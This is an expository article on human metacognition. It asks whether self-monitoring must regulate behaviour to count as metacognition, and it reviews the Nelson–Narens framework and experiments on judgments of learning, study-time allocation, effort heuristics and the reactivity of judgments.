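# Monitoring and control in metacognition: must self-evaluation regulate behaviour to count?

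## The monitoring-and-control framework and the question it raises

Metacognition, or cognition about cognition, is a person's knowledge of their own memory, learning and reasoning, and their efforts to regulate them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits the term to the child psychologist John Flavell, who coined it in the 1970s by analogy with "metalanguage", a language for describing another language. Experiments had begun by 1965, when the psychologist J. T. Hart showed that people who cannot recall an answer can still predict, better than chance, whether they will recognise it later.

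*Metacognitive aspects of memory* (Koriat and Helstrup, 2007) describes a student preparing for an exam as doing two sorts of thing at once. She reads, relates the material to what she already knows, fills gaps by inference and tries to memorise. These processes make up the object level, the cognitive activity that the meta-level watches and regulates. At the meta-level, she judges how well she has mastered each chapter, which is monitoring, and decides what to reread, how long to spend on it and when to stop, which is control. If she monitors her learning poorly, she may fall into an "illusion of knowing", stop studying too early and be surprised by a low mark, even though her memory works well.

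Koriat and Helstrup do not think the line between the levels is sharp, since the same process can serve ordinary thinking at one moment and supervision at another. A student who recalls a definition, for example, might be practising it or checking whether she knows it. Monitoring is also not the only influence on control. Her goals, her beliefs about which methods work and the time left before the exam all affect what she does next.

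### Two levels and a model

The terms come from *Metamemory*, by the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990). Their framework rests on three principles. First, cognition splits into at least two related levels, the meta-level and the object level. Second, the meta-level contains a dynamic model of the object level, such as a mental simulation. Third, information flows between the levels in two directions, as monitoring and as control. The student's model would be something like a running estimate of which chapters she knows and how quickly she is learning the others.

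Nelson and Narens support their claim that there must be a model with a theorem from cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system with states S, a regulator with actions R, and outcomes Z that depend on both. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which measures how widely the outcomes scatter, is as low as possible.

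In any given state, every action that an optimal regulator takes must produce the same outcome. If two of its actions led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction made the outcomes more unequal in frequency, would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. One can therefore keep a single action per state and discard the rest without changing the entropy, which leaves a mapping h from S to R.

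A student who wants to master every item without wasting time must study hard items for a long time and easy items for a short time. Only this rule gives the same outcome for every item. Her actions therefore mirror the difficulty of the items, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

Conant and Ashby's theorem gives little support to Nelson and Narens's second principle. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that it covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and that others may do equally well while being "unnecessarily complex". Thobani raises a deeper, philosophical objection in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. In Thobani's example, a golf green slopes so that the ball drops into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees regulates perfectly, and its angle is a (constant) function of where the hole is, so it qualifies as a model of the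 hole's location even though it carries no information about it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) replace the theorem with one that has weaker assumptions. They prove that whenever an agent succeeds at regulation, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment that update with its sensory input. But they allow that the model may be trivial, and they hold that the observer attributes it to the agent. Nelson and Narens's second principle is therefore better read as a hypothesis about how human memory works than as a mathematical necessity.

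Conant and Ashby's theorem starts from successful control and derives a model. They do not prove that a system with a model must exercise control, so a system might have an excellent model of its own memory and regulate nothing. Thobani's stricter notion of a model ties modelling more closely to control, because it requires a model to make predictions that represent the target and that the agent can use to guide behaviour. It does not require the agent to actually use them.

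### Speaking, listening and spying

Nelson and Narens compare the two flows of information to a telephone handset. Control is like speaking into it. The meta-level changes the state of the object-level process, or replaces the process with another, and so initiates, continues or terminates an action, as when the student opens chapter four, keeps reading or shuts the book. Continuing counts as control because the situation has changed in the meantime, even if the activity has the same name. Their example is a game player who misses an easy shot as the pressure builds. Monitoring is like listening. Information from the object level updates the meta-level's model, even if the update records only that time has passed and nothing has changed. The relation is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta-level.

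Control is like speaking into a telephone handset, in that it gives the speaker no information about the other end of the line. Nelson and Narens therefore hold that control needs a monitoring component that is "logically (even if not always psychologically) independent" of it.

Nelson and Narens describe three mechanisms besides the full loop. One has no feedback, like a student who follows a printed timetable regardless of what she has learned. Another is symmetric, like two department chairmen discussing their respective departments, where neither is a meta-level to the other. The most useful here is the "spylike" mechanism, which has information about a system but no control over it. They liken it to a time traveller who is not allowed to affect history.

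They deny outright that the symmetric mechanism contains a meta-level, but they make no such denial about the spy, so it is unclear whether they would call the spy's monitoring metacognition. The spy's place among the contrast cases suggests that it lacks something essential, and their third principle names both monitoring and control. But if monitoring is logically independent of control, a system can monitor without controlling anything. Their remarks about people also leave room for this, since they say only that a system that monitors itself "may use its own introspections as input" when it changes its behaviour. The framework describes the complete loop very well, but it does not settle whether monitoring alone counts as metacognition.

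### Four judgments and the decisions beside them

Monitoring includes several kinds of judgment. Nelson and Narens distinguish predictions of future performance from confidence in a retrieved answer, and they divide the predictions according to the state of the item when the judgment is made. Their framework places each kind of judgment alongside decisions it might inform.

| Judgment | What the person estimates | Decision it may inform |
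|---|---|---|
| Ease of learning | Before study, how hard an item will be to learn | What kind of processing to use; how to plan study time |
| Judgment of learning | During or after study, how likely they are to recall the item later | How much more time to give it; when to stop |
| Feeling of knowing | Whether an item they cannot now recall is nevertheless in memory | Whether to start a search; how to search; when to give up |
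| Retrospective confidence | How likely a retrieved answer is to be correct | Whether to give the answer or withhold it |

The three forward-looking judgments correlate only weakly with one another, which suggests that they draw on different aspects of memory. Their links to behaviour are also specific. In earlier work by Nelson and colleagues, people searched longer before giving up on a question when their feeling of knowing was stronger, but the strength of that feeling was unrelated to how long they took to produce a wrong answer. A judgment's effect on one decision is therefore not evidence that it affects another.

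Most evidence about these judgments comes from what people report, and Nelson and Narens are careful about how far to trust it. They treat introspection as data to explain, much as a specialist in optics studies a telescope to learn what it shows correctly and where it distorts, while an early astronomer took the image at face value. One experiment they describe shows why. When people failed to recall an answer, researchers very briefly flashed either the correct answer or nonsense. Subsequent recall was 28% after the correct answer and 10% after nonsense, but the feeling-of-knowing ratings hardly differed (5.4 and 5.2), so the flash had affected memory in a way that monitoring did not pick up.

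### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be accurate in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the proportion of answers that are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, whatever its average level. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe a person who gives 90% confidence to every correct answer and 80% to every error, but gets only 60% of answers right. This person discriminates perfectly but is overconfident.

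Suppose a student answers six of ten exam questions correctly, with an average confidence of 86%. She is overconfident by 26 points, but her discrimination is excellent because she is more confident in every correct answer than in any error. A classmate also gets six right but gives 60% confidence to each answer, and so is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell correct answers from errors. If both leave blank any answer below 85% confidence, the overconfident student submits six answers, all correct, and the classmate submits none. At a threshold of 50%, both answer everything. No threshold helps the classmate, since each one admits all ten answers or none. The overconfident student can choose a threshold that separates her correct answers from her errors, provided she does not take her percentages literally.

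Researchers also call discrimination "sensitivity" or "resolution", and a departure from calibration "bias". Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, stress that both measures depend on how well the person performs the task. Someone who guesses every answer gets some right by luck but cannot tell which ones. Fleming and Lau correct for this by dividing meta-d′, which measures the evidence available to confidence, by d′, which measures the evidence available to the decision. A ratio of 1 means that confidence loses none of the evidence available to the decision. Pournaghdali and colleagues caution that calibration may affect this ratio too.

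None of these measures depends on what the person does with their confidence. The overconfident student would score the same if she handed in all ten answers and never thought about her ratings again.

### The coupling requirement

Coupling is a causal link through which the result of monitoring affects control. The coupling requirement is the claim that self-evaluation is metacognition only if it regulates what the system does. A student might rate, quite accurately, how well she knows each page of her textbook while an invigilator turns the pages at a fixed pace, so that her ratings have no effect on how she studies. Under the coupling requirement, her ratings are not metacognition, or at least not on that occasion.

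Current definitions differ on such a case. In the *Open Encyclopedia* entry, metacognition "predicts the feasibility and regulates the performance of cognitive actions", so regulation is part of the definition. Pournaghdali and colleagues define it as knowledge about one's own cognitive processes and their products. They value what that knowledge makes possible, such as using a pill organiser after noticing that one forgets doses, but their definition would also cover someone who notices and does nothing. The arguments for and against requiring regulation need evidence from people, animals and machines, and four questions help to sort that evidence: what does the system monitor, what does the result change, does altering the signal alter the behaviour, and who set the rule that links the signal to the behaviour?

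People can predict their own success without looking inward. In an experiment reported by Nelson and Narens, one person, the Target, failed to answer 15 general-knowledge questions and then ranked them by how likely they were to recognise each answer. An Observer who had watched the Target's attempts ranked the same questions, and so did a Judge who had never seen the Target. All three did better than chance. The Target did better than the Judge, with the Observer in between, so people do have some private information about their memories. But general knowledge about which questions are hard is also a good guide. In another study, feelings of knowing predicted people's later performance less well (average correlation 0.28) than simple norms for how often others recalled the answers (0.38). An apparent self-assessment may therefore have a first-order explanation, one that appeals only to representations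 of the world, its risks and its rewards. Metacognition also requires that the system monitor something cognitive. Otherwise, according to one objection in the *Open Encyclopedia* entry, keeping one's balance would be metacognitive too.

A rating on a scale is behaviour, but it counts as control in Nelson and Narens's sense only if it starts, sustains, changes or stops some object-level process. Even when study does change, monitoring may not be the reason. A student who switches to easier chapters may have judged the hard ones impossible to learn, or may only have noticed that time was short.

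Correlation leaves a similar gap, because a difficult chapter could both lower the student's judgment and lengthen her reading without the judgment affecting the reading. Koriat and Helstrup note that much of the research assumes that monitoring causes control. Experiments that change the signal but not the underlying knowledge are more telling. Koriat and Helstrup cite one by Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter, who asked people to decide quickly whether they could retrieve the answer to an arithmetic problem or would have to compute it. Repeated exposure to parts of a problem made people more inclined to say they knew the answer, whether or not it was available to them. A misleading feeling of knowing can thus misdirect the choice of strategy. But the judgment and the choice were almost a single response here, so the experiment is stronger evidence that familiarity affects the choice than that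 it does so through a separate judgment.

Even a causal signal does not determine an action by itself, since whether someone with 70% confidence answers or stays silent depends on their threshold for answering. Nelson and Narens suppose that people adjust such thresholds to costs and rewards, and that a student sets her own standard of mastery from the test she expects and how much she expects to forget before it. The threshold can also shift without a change in memory. In studies they cite, marijuana made people readier to output wrong answers without changing how many they recalled correctly. In artificial systems, someone else may have chosen the standard. Virgo and colleagues define regulation relative to a set of "good" states, which an observer supplies and which is not a physical property of the regulator. If the regulator is a robot, that observer may be its designer.

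## How judgments of learning guide study

A learner with limited time has to decide which items to study and how long to spend on each. Kornell and Bjork (2007) call these the two most frequently investigated components of self-regulated study. Both decisions could draw on judgments of learning. Experimenters can record the judgments, the study decisions and later recall separately, so the link from these judgments to study decisions is the best-studied route from monitoring to control in people.

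### Two models of study time

In the older model, discrepancy reduction, the learner sets a target level of learning, judges how far each item falls short of it, and gives priority to the items that fall furthest short. She studies an item until she judges that it has reached the target, then moves on. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005), in *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation*, point out that if an item is too hard for her to learn, her judgment never reaches the target, so the model implies that in principle she should study it forever.

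Their alternative takes its name from the region of proximal learning, the material just beyond what a person has already mastered. The learner first drops every item she judges she already knows. She then starts on the remaining item that seems closest to being known and works towards the harder ones. While she studies, she monitors how fast her judgment of learning is rising, and she stops when this judged rate of learning falls below some minimum. If J(t) is her judgment after t seconds, the rate is the slope dJ/dt.

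A learner's rate of learning can approach zero because she has learned the item, because she has taken in all she can for now, or because she is getting nowhere. Metcalfe and Kornell compare her to an animal that leaves a feeding patch when its intake of food declines. The lowest rate at which she will keep studying an item rises when time is short or when she has plenty of easier items to turn to. A high rate would feel like interest and a low one like boredom, so they do not assume that she calculates anything.

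Suppose a student has twelve seconds to study three Spanish words, *familia* (family), *volver* (turn) and *buhardilla* (skylight). Her judgments of learning are accurate. She aims for a 90% chance of recalling each word, and studying can't raise it any higher. She keeps studying a word only while her chance of recalling it rises by at least one percentage point per second.

| Word | Judgment at start | Gain per second | Discrepancy reduction | Region of proximal learning |
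|---|---|---|---|---|
| *familia* | 80% | 10 points | 0 s, ends at 80% | 1 s, ends at 90% |
| *volver* | 50% | 4 points | 0 s, ends at 50% | 10 s, ends at 90% |
| *buhardilla* | 10% | 0.5 points | 12 s, ends at 16% | 1 s, ends at 10.5% |

Under discrepancy reduction, the learner begins with *buhardilla*, which is 80 points short of the target, and is still studying it when her time runs out. Under the region-of-proximal-learning model, she finishes *familia* and *volver* in eleven seconds. She then has one second left for *buhardilla*, which is enough to notice that she is hardly making progress on it. She can expect to recall about 1.5 words under discrepancy reduction and 1.9 under the region-of-proximal-learning model.

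That advantage depends on the rates. If *buhardilla* gained seven points per second, discrepancy reduction would do better. The difference between the models also shrinks when time is plentiful. With three minutes and a very low minimum rate, under either model the student would bring all three words to 90% and spend nearly all her time on *buhardilla*. So finding that people study hard items longest does not show which model they follow. Koriat and Helstrup add that the learner's goal also matters, since people who aim to recall only a few items concentrate on the easier ones.

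### What learners choose

For years the published evidence seemed to favour discrepancy reduction. Metcalfe, in *Is Study Time Allocated Selectively to a Region of Proximal Learning?* (2002), cites a review of 46 experimental conditions. People spent more time on the harder items in 35 of them, and they did not favour the easy items in any. But nearly all of these experiments presented items one at a time with no time limit, so spending time on a hard item did not reduce the time available for an easy one.

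*The Dynamics of Learning and Allocation of Study Time* (Metcalfe and Kornell, 2003) tested how people divide limited study time among items of different difficulty. Twelve Columbia University students saw three English words at a time, one easy, one of medium difficulty and one difficult, and clicked on a word to reveal its Spanish translation. They had 5 seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute for each set of three. They usually chose the easy word first (70% of first choices), the medium word second (86% of second choices) and the difficult word third (69% of third choices). They spent most time on the medium words and shifted towards harder ones when they had longer. Between the shortest and longest limits, the average time on a difficult word rose from 0.7 to 8.6 seconds, but recall of those words did not improve significantly (from 1% to 4%).

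These choices fit the region of proximal learning, but they are weak evidence that the students were monitoring themselves. Metcalfe and Kornell had told them that the easy words were on the left and the difficult ones on the right, so they could have followed the labels without judging their own learning. Layout itself also affects study time. In *Allocation of Study Time in Chinese Junior School Students*, pupils with no time limit spent 16.4 seconds on the moderate items when the difficult item came first, and 7.9 seconds when the easy item did. Labels and layout are not the whole explanation, however, since Metcalfe found that experts chose harder items than novices did, which suggests that what a person already knows also affects their choices.

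The 2005 experiments tested the role of judgments more directly. In one, people studied 24 Spanish translations for four seconds each, gave a judgment of learning for each, and took a test. The computer then removed the words they got right and let them choose half of the rest to study again. They preferred the words they thought they were closest to knowing. The words they chose had an average judgment of 37%, against 25% for the words they declined.

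This result helps explain earlier findings that seemed to show the opposite. Metcalfe and Kornell discuss a 1994 experiment by Nelson and colleagues in which restudy requests had an almost perfect negative correlation with judgments of learning. Participants had to choose half the items for restudy, and a test showed that they already knew over 45% of the items. Simply dropping the known items would have led to nearly the same choices.

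The correlation between judgments of learning and study choices is a poor measure of control sensitivity, which is how closely a person's decisions follow their own confidence. Dropping known items lowers the correlation, and preferring nearly known items raises it. These effects can cancel out, so a learner who followed her judgments exactly could have a correlation of zero.

The evidence about stopping is less clear. Metcalfe and Kornell asked 19 people for a judgment of learning at the moment they stopped studying each word. Most of these judgments were below 100%, and on later trials they were spread over the whole scale, which is hard to reconcile with a single target. People also studied longer when their judgment rose more from the start of study (a correlation of 0.40), and Metcalfe and Kornell take this as evidence that people use their judged rate of learning to decide when to stop.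 But longer study gives people more time to learn, so the correlation could arise even if they stopped at random. To test the rule properly, an experimenter would have to sample judgments repeatedly during study and check whether people stop when their judgments level off.

### Do the judgments cause the choices?

Even a strong correlation between judgments of learning and study choices might not be causal, because poor learning could lower the judgment and separately prompt more study. Effort can also affect judgments, since people may judge an item to be hard because they have already put effort into it.

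In *Evidence That Judgments of Learning Are Causally Related to Study Choice* (2008), Janet Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn tried to separate judgments of learning from actual learning. They showed people some word pairs three times in a first round and once in a second, and other pairs once and then three times. After the second round, people recalled the two sets equally well. But they gave lower judgments of learning to the pairs they had seen only once in the first round, perhaps because they remembered doing badly on them. They also chose to restudy more of those pairs. When people made their judgments after a delay, both differences disappeared.

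In another experiment, Metcalfe and Finn tested the reverse case, in which recall differed but judgments did not. They used forward pairs of related words, in which the first word readily brings the second to mind, and backward pairs, in which the association runs mainly the other way. People gave both kinds similar judgments but recalled the backward pairs much less well, and their study choices again followed the judgments.

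A correlation between judgments of learning and study choices could arise simply because people choose items they have learned badly. In Metcalfe and Finn's first experiment, people had learned both sets equally well and still chose differently, so their choices must have depended on something other than how well they had learned. A likely explanation is what they believed about their learning. The design does not completely isolate the judgment, though, because the memory of an earlier failure could affect the judgment and the choice separately. The simpler explanation is that the memory affects the choice through the judgment, since choices varied with judgments in every experiment.

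Learners may still choose not to restudy items they judge poorly learned. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* describes a learner who gives very low judgments to 40 of 60 items but does not want to restudy all 40. Choosing to restudy an item commits her to more work, whereas rating it does not.

Asking for judgments can also change the behaviour that researchers want to explain. In *Making Judgments of Learning Increases Restudy Choices*, people who rated their learning of unrelated word pairs chose more of them for restudy. They also remembered the pairs less well, so they may have been making up for weaker learning. *Are restudy decisions reactively altered by judgments of learning?* cites an earlier study in which people's study times depended less on difficulty when they made judgments. A link between monitoring and control found in the laboratory may therefore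 result partly from asking people for judgments.

### Does the control help?

The coupling requirement is that monitoring regulates study. A learner can meet it even if her judgments lead her to make poor study choices. Observing what people freely choose to do is not enough to show whether this regulation improves learning.

Metcalfe and Kornell set the study times themselves instead of letting students choose. They showed another twelve students easy, medium and difficult Spanish words, giving ten seconds to words at one level of difficulty and one second to the others. Students recalled 32% of all the words when the medium words got the extra time, 27% when the easy words did and 25% when the difficult words did. Only the difference between 32% and 25% was statistically significant.

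A further experiment suggested why. Easy words improved most in the first half-second and then levelled off, while medium words went on improving for longer. The students' choice to look briefly at the easy words and then study the medium ones for longer therefore seems sensible for this material. But this result does not show that students learn more by choosing for themselves than by following a schedule, and Metcalfe and Kornell still considered that an open question in their 2005 paper.

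The best-known evidence that control can fail comes from a 1988 experiment by Thomas Nelson and R. Jacob Leonesio. They told learners to study until they were sure they would recall every item, but the learners then recalled only 49%. These learners spent up to ten seconds more per item than people told to work quickly, mostly on the hardest items, and gained so little that Nelson and Leonesio called the effect "labor in vain". The learners may have overestimated what they knew, or they may have realised that they were not learning some items and given up. The experiment also does not show that they could have done better by spending the extra time elsewhere.

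A 1972 experiment by Richard Atkinson, which Metcalfe and Kornell describe, did include such a comparison. People who chose which German words to study did 53% better than people whose words a computer chose at random. When the computer favoured words that its model classed as partly learned, people did 108% better than the random group. Atkinson concluded that learners are poor judges of what to study. But his instructions may have held them back. He had told them to concentrate on words they did not know, and they did almost exactly as well as a group for whom the computer just left out the words already learned.

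*On the Effectiveness of Self-Paced Learning* (Tullis, 2010; later published with Aaron Benjamin) compared self-paced and imposed study with total time held equal. One student in each of 74 pairs studied 80 words at their own pace. The partner saw the same words in the same order, each for the self-paced student's average time per word. Tullis measured how well both students could tell the studied words from new ones, on a scale where zero is chance. The self-paced students scored 1.73 and their partners 1.51.

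A second experiment added to each group a third student, who got more time on the words that earlier participants had found hard to recognise. The self-paced students scored 1.48, those with equal time per word 1.27, and those with time based on difficulty 0.99. Allocating time by the words' general difficulty therefore worked less well than letting learners control it themselves. In case the irregular timing was itself disruptive, Tullis made it less variable for half of the students whose time was based on difficulty, but their scores did not differ significantly from the other half's.

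Self-pacing mainly helped students who gave more time to the harder words. Across both experiments, these students, 65 of the 152 self-pacers, scored 1.77, compared with 1.32 for their equal-time partners. The other self-pacers scored 1.53, compared with 1.45 for their partners. Tullis sees this as support for a discrepancy-reduction strategy but cautions that the students who used it may have differed in other ways.

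Another reason for caution is that chance may have determined which group many students fell into. Tullis sorted students by the correlation between their study times and the difficulty of the words. These correlations averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13. With about 80 words, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.11.

If the effect is real, it need not conflict with Metcalfe and Kornell's results. A few extra seconds may be enough to make a hard word recognisable, but not to learn the Spanish for "skylight". The best allocation of time depends on how much each item gains from more study, and a learner may not find it under either model of study choice.

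Later work on vocabulary also favours self-pacing. In *The efficacy of self-paced study in multitrial learning* (2015), English speakers learned Dutch words either at their own pace or at one of four fixed rates, with total time equal. Self-pacing beat most of the fixed rates, but did no better than twelve presentations of two seconds each. In a second experiment, everyone set their own pace, but some had to spend the same total time on every word. Those who could divide their time freely recalled more, so some of the benefit of self-pacing comes from how people divide their time among words.

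If monitoring guides study, more accurate monitoring should lead to better learning. Keith Thiede, Mary Anderson and David Therriault tested this in 2003 by having people read several texts. Some readers wrote five keywords for each text after a delay, some wrote them immediately after reading, and some wrote none. The delayed-keyword group judged their understanding more accurately, made better choices about what to reread and did better on tests overall. But writing the keywords might have improved their learning directly, since it involves recalling the text. *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts* (2023) reports that delaying a judgment did not in itself improve learning, which makes one version of this objection less likely but does not rule out an effect of the keywords.

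People can also make better study decisions if they base them on better evidence. In *Learners Ability to Decide What Not to Study* (2017), all participants tried to recall each item before deciding whether to restudy it. Those who rated their confidence in that attempt before deciding were better at identifying the items that needed more study than those who made a judgment of learning instead.

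But people can have good evidence about their memory and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Karpicke (2009) let students decide whether to study an item, test themselves on it or remove it from the list. Many removed an item once they could recall it, believing they had learned it, and later remembered the removed items poorly. They were right that they could recall the items at the time, but they needed to keep practising to remember them later.

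## How effort feeds back into judgments of learning

Research on restudy choices examines what learners do after making a judgment of learning. But people usually make that judgment after studying, when they know how hard they have just worked. Koriat, Ma'ayan and Nussinson (2006) argue in *The Intricate Relationships Between Monitoring and Control in Metacognition* that learners often judge by that effort, so that control comes first and monitoring is based on its results.

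In an unpublished experiment from 1983, Koriat let some people study word pairs at their own pace and gave others the same average time on every pair. The self-paced learners spent longer on the harder pairs but still recalled fewer of them. Rated ease predicted recall as well for these learners (a correlation of 0.82) as for the fixed-time group (0.76). When Koriat repeated the experiment and asked for judgments of learning, the self-paced learners correctly expected to recall fewer of the hard pairs. If they were spending the extra time to learn those pairs as well as the easy ones, they seemed to know that it was not working.

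### Running from the bear

Koriat and colleagues compare the puzzle to a question psychologist William James raised in 1884. The common-sense view is that we run from a bear because we feel frightened, but James thought we feel frightened because we run. Fear and running go together on either view, so Koriat and colleagues look at how much of each there is. Running faster should leave people feeling safer if fear drives the running, but more afraid if they infer their fear from how they run.

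Koriat and colleagues apply the same logic to study time. In goal-driven regulation, a learner chooses to spend extra time on a topic, perhaps because it is worth more marks, and the extra time should make her more confident. In data-driven regulation, she gives each item as much time as it seems to need, and takes a long struggle as a sign that she will forget it. They call this inference the memorizing-effort heuristic and think people use it unconsciously. Judgments of learning should therefore rise with study time when regulation is goal-driven and fall with it when regulation is data-driven.

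In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, 20 students studied 60 Hebrew word pairs at their own pace and gave a judgment of learning after each. The researchers split each student's pairs in half by study time. The pairs studied for less time averaged 4.8 seconds and a judgment of 68%, while those studied longer averaged 10.7 seconds and 44%. Effort was a reasonable guide to later recall, since four months later the students recalled 11% of the quickly studied pairs and 4% of the others.

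Students might have seen at a glance that a pair was hard, and so studied it for longer and given it a lower judgment of learning. When Koriat and colleagues controlled for other people's ratings of difficulty, the correlation between study time and judgment was weaker but still negative (−0.24). That control is incomplete, because a pair that most people find easy may look hard to a particular student.

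Koriat and colleagues also claim that judgments are accurate because they draw on effort, but their data support only a modest version of this claim. Controlling for study time reduced the correlation between judgments and recall only from 0.22 to 0.16. In another experiment, students made some judgments immediately and others after studying further pairs. The delayed judgments depended less on study time but predicted recall much better (0.79 against 0.44), probably because students could try to retrieve the answer, which is better evidence of later recall than the effort of learning it.

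Whether the effort counts as control is also debatable. In another experiment, each self-paced student had a partner who saw every pair for as long as the student had chosen to study it. Study time correlated more strongly with the self-paced students' judgments (−0.60) than with their partners' (−0.36), but the partners' judgments were about as accurate. The partners did not control the timing, so they must have used some other cue. Koriat and colleagues think that both groups relied on how effortful the learning felt, and that study time is a good measure of this only for people who set their own pace.

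In Nelson and Narens's terms, though, the felt difficulty of learning a pair is information from the object level, and using it is ordinary monitoring. If the pair determines how long study lasts, the meta-level may not be controlling anything. Koriat and colleagues acknowledge that one could reserve "feedback from control" for deliberate effort, but they choose not to. They also do not settle what makes a learner stop. They raise the possibility that she monitors her effort and stops when it no longer increases, in which case monitoring would guide control after all.

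### Both patterns in one task

Koriat and colleagues varied the reward to produce goal-driven and data-driven regulation together. Sixteen students learned word pairs worth either one point or three, and saw the value before each pair. Over three rounds, they spent longer on the three-point pairs (4.2 seconds against 3.5) and gave them higher judgments of learning (66.9% against 63.0%). But among pairs of equal value, they gave lower judgments to the ones they had studied for longer. The same two patterns appeared when 46 students solved visual puzzles for one or five points and rated their confidence in each answer.

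The results were different under severe time pressure. Koriat and colleagues gave students sets of six words to learn and led them to believe they had only 15 minutes for 40 sets. These students spent more time on the easy sets, and their judgments of learning rose with study time even among sets of equal value.

| Task | Low-reward to high-reward items | Among low-reward items | Among high-reward items |
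|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | +5.3 | −8.2 | −7.0 |
| Sets of six words, time pressure | +2.7 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Visual puzzles | +0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

*Change in judgment or confidence, in percentage points, for each extra second.*

The reversal depends on the material. In a pilot with word pairs, students under time pressure still seemed to give the hard pairs more time. Koriat and colleagues suspect that when an item takes only a few seconds, people find finishing it easier than abandoning it.

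The positive relation between rewards and judgments is weaker evidence than it seems. Students knew what each pair was worth, so they may have given valuable pairs higher judgments without considering how long they had studied them. The extra study time also did not improve their recall (68.7% for three-point pairs and 68.8% for one-point pairs). The results under time pressure do suggest that monitoring guided control, but probably through a quick early assessment of each set, and Koriat and colleagues recorded a judgment only at the end. They acknowledge that their evidence about causation is mainly correlational.

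The puzzles also show that people rely on effort even when it is uninformative. On one of the two kinds of puzzle, students did no better than chance. Their speed was unrelated to whether they were right, but they were still more confident in their quicker answers.

### Attributing effort to the material or to oneself

If extra study can either raise or lower a judgment, learners need some way of telling why they worked harder. *The Effects of Goal-Driven and Data-Driven Regulation on Metacognitive Monitoring During Learning* (Koriat, Ackerman and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2009 experiment in which Koriat and Nussinson manipulated how people explained their effort. They asked people to adopt a facial expression that creates a feeling of effort. People gave lower judgments when they were led to attribute the effort to the material, and higher ones when they were led to attribute it to their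 own goals. This is better causal evidence than the correlations, because the experimenters produced the feeling of effort.

Children learn to use effort as a cue before they can separate its sources. In earlier work reviewed by Koriat, Ackerman and colleagues, judgments of learning fell as study time rose among children in third grade (a correlation of −0.24), fifth grade (−0.29) and sixth grade (−0.18), but not in first or second grade. The youngest children also recalled fewer of the items they had studied longer, so the cue was available to them but they did not use it. When asked, sixth graders said that longer study would improve recall, yet other children their age gave lower judgments to items they had studied longer. This supports the idea that the heuristic is not a belief people consciously apply.

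The 2014 experiments tested whether fifth and sixth graders could consider rewards and difficulty together. Forty children studied 24 word pairs, each worth one star or five, with related and unrelated pairs in separate blocks. They spent longer on the five-star pairs (10.2 seconds against 7.8) and gave them slightly higher judgments (70.8 against 67.9 on a 100-point scale). But among pairs of equal value, their judgments did not fall significantly with study time, though their recall did.

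Another forty children studied the same pairs with the rewards in separate blocks and related and unrelated pairs mixed together. This time, their judgments fell from 70 for quickly studied pairs to 60 for slowly studied ones, and the reward made almost no difference. The children seemed to notice whichever source of effort varied from one pair to the next. Ninth graders and college students responded to both sources, and fifth and sixth graders could do so with a procedure that helped them separate the two.

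When rewards and difficulty both varied within one list, the children still spent longer on the five-star pairs but did not give them significantly higher judgments of learning. So goals can change how long children study without a detectable change in their judgments.

### The items that seem hopeless

On the data-driven account, judgments should fall steadily as study time rises. Undorf and Ackerman (2017), in *The puzzle of study time allocation for the most challenging items*, found a curved relationship instead. People spent longer on items they thought they were less likely to recall, but they spent about as much time on the items with the lowest judgments as on those with moderately low ones.

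Discrepancy reduction does not predict this, since it implies that learners end with the same judgment for every item. The region-of-proximal-learning model allows for a curve, because learners quickly drop hopeless items. But it also implies that more motivated learners persist longer with these items, which should straighten the curve.

Undorf and Ackerman compare this with Ackerman's diminishing criterion model, in which learners accept lower and lower confidence as time passes and stop at a time limit. Suppose a learner starts by wanting 90% confidence, lowers her standard by five points per second and allows at most ten seconds. She might stop on an easy item after two seconds at 80% and on a harder one after six seconds at 60%. She would study two very hard items, at 30% and 10%, for the full ten seconds. Across these items, her study time rises as her judgments fall and then levels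 off.

In three experiments, Undorf and Ackerman varied how much students wanted to learn or how long they had. Asking for complete mastery and offering prizes raised typical study time from 4.8 to 7.6 seconds per pair, but the curve was just as pronounced. Offering more points for some pairs did not change the curve significantly either. Limiting students to six minutes for 60 items flattened the curve, whereas the region-of-proximal-learning model predicts that time pressure makes it more pronounced. These results favour the time-limit explanation. The time-pressure result is a weaker test of the diminishing criterion model, though, because that model could also have accommodated an unchanged curve.

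The diminishing criterion model also weakens the argument from the bear. In the example, the learner uses her confidence to decide when to stop on the first two items, so monitoring guides control, yet her judgments fall as study time rises. A negative correlation therefore does not show that control came first. Undorf and Ackerman still think that data-driven regulation explains how people study easy items, and that hard items make people more strategic.

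### When asking changes the answer

All these experiments ask people to report judgments of learning. Researchers long assumed that asking would not change how people learn. Ingendahl (2025), in *On Reactivity to Immediate Judgments of Learning*, attributes this assumption to the idea that learners monitor themselves anyway. To test it, experimenters have two groups study the same related and unrelated word pairs and ask only one group for judgments.

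Ingendahl, Halamish and Undorf (2025), in *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?*, combined 344 results from 175 experiments with 15,079 adults. Making these judgments improved memory by 0.22 standard deviations on average. It improved memory for related pairs (0.44) and slightly harmed it for unrelated ones (−0.09). The true average benefit may be smaller, since they found signs that researchers were more likely to publish positive effects.

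There is no agreed explanation for why making a judgment helps people learn related word pairs but harms their learning of unrelated ones. Making the judgment might draw attention to the link between related words, but this would not explain the harm. It might compete with study for attention, but this would not explain the benefit. Or it might lead learners to concentrate on the easy pairs, which would explain both effects. However, the effects should then appear only when a list mixes easy and hard pairs, and the meta-analysis found no such dependence.

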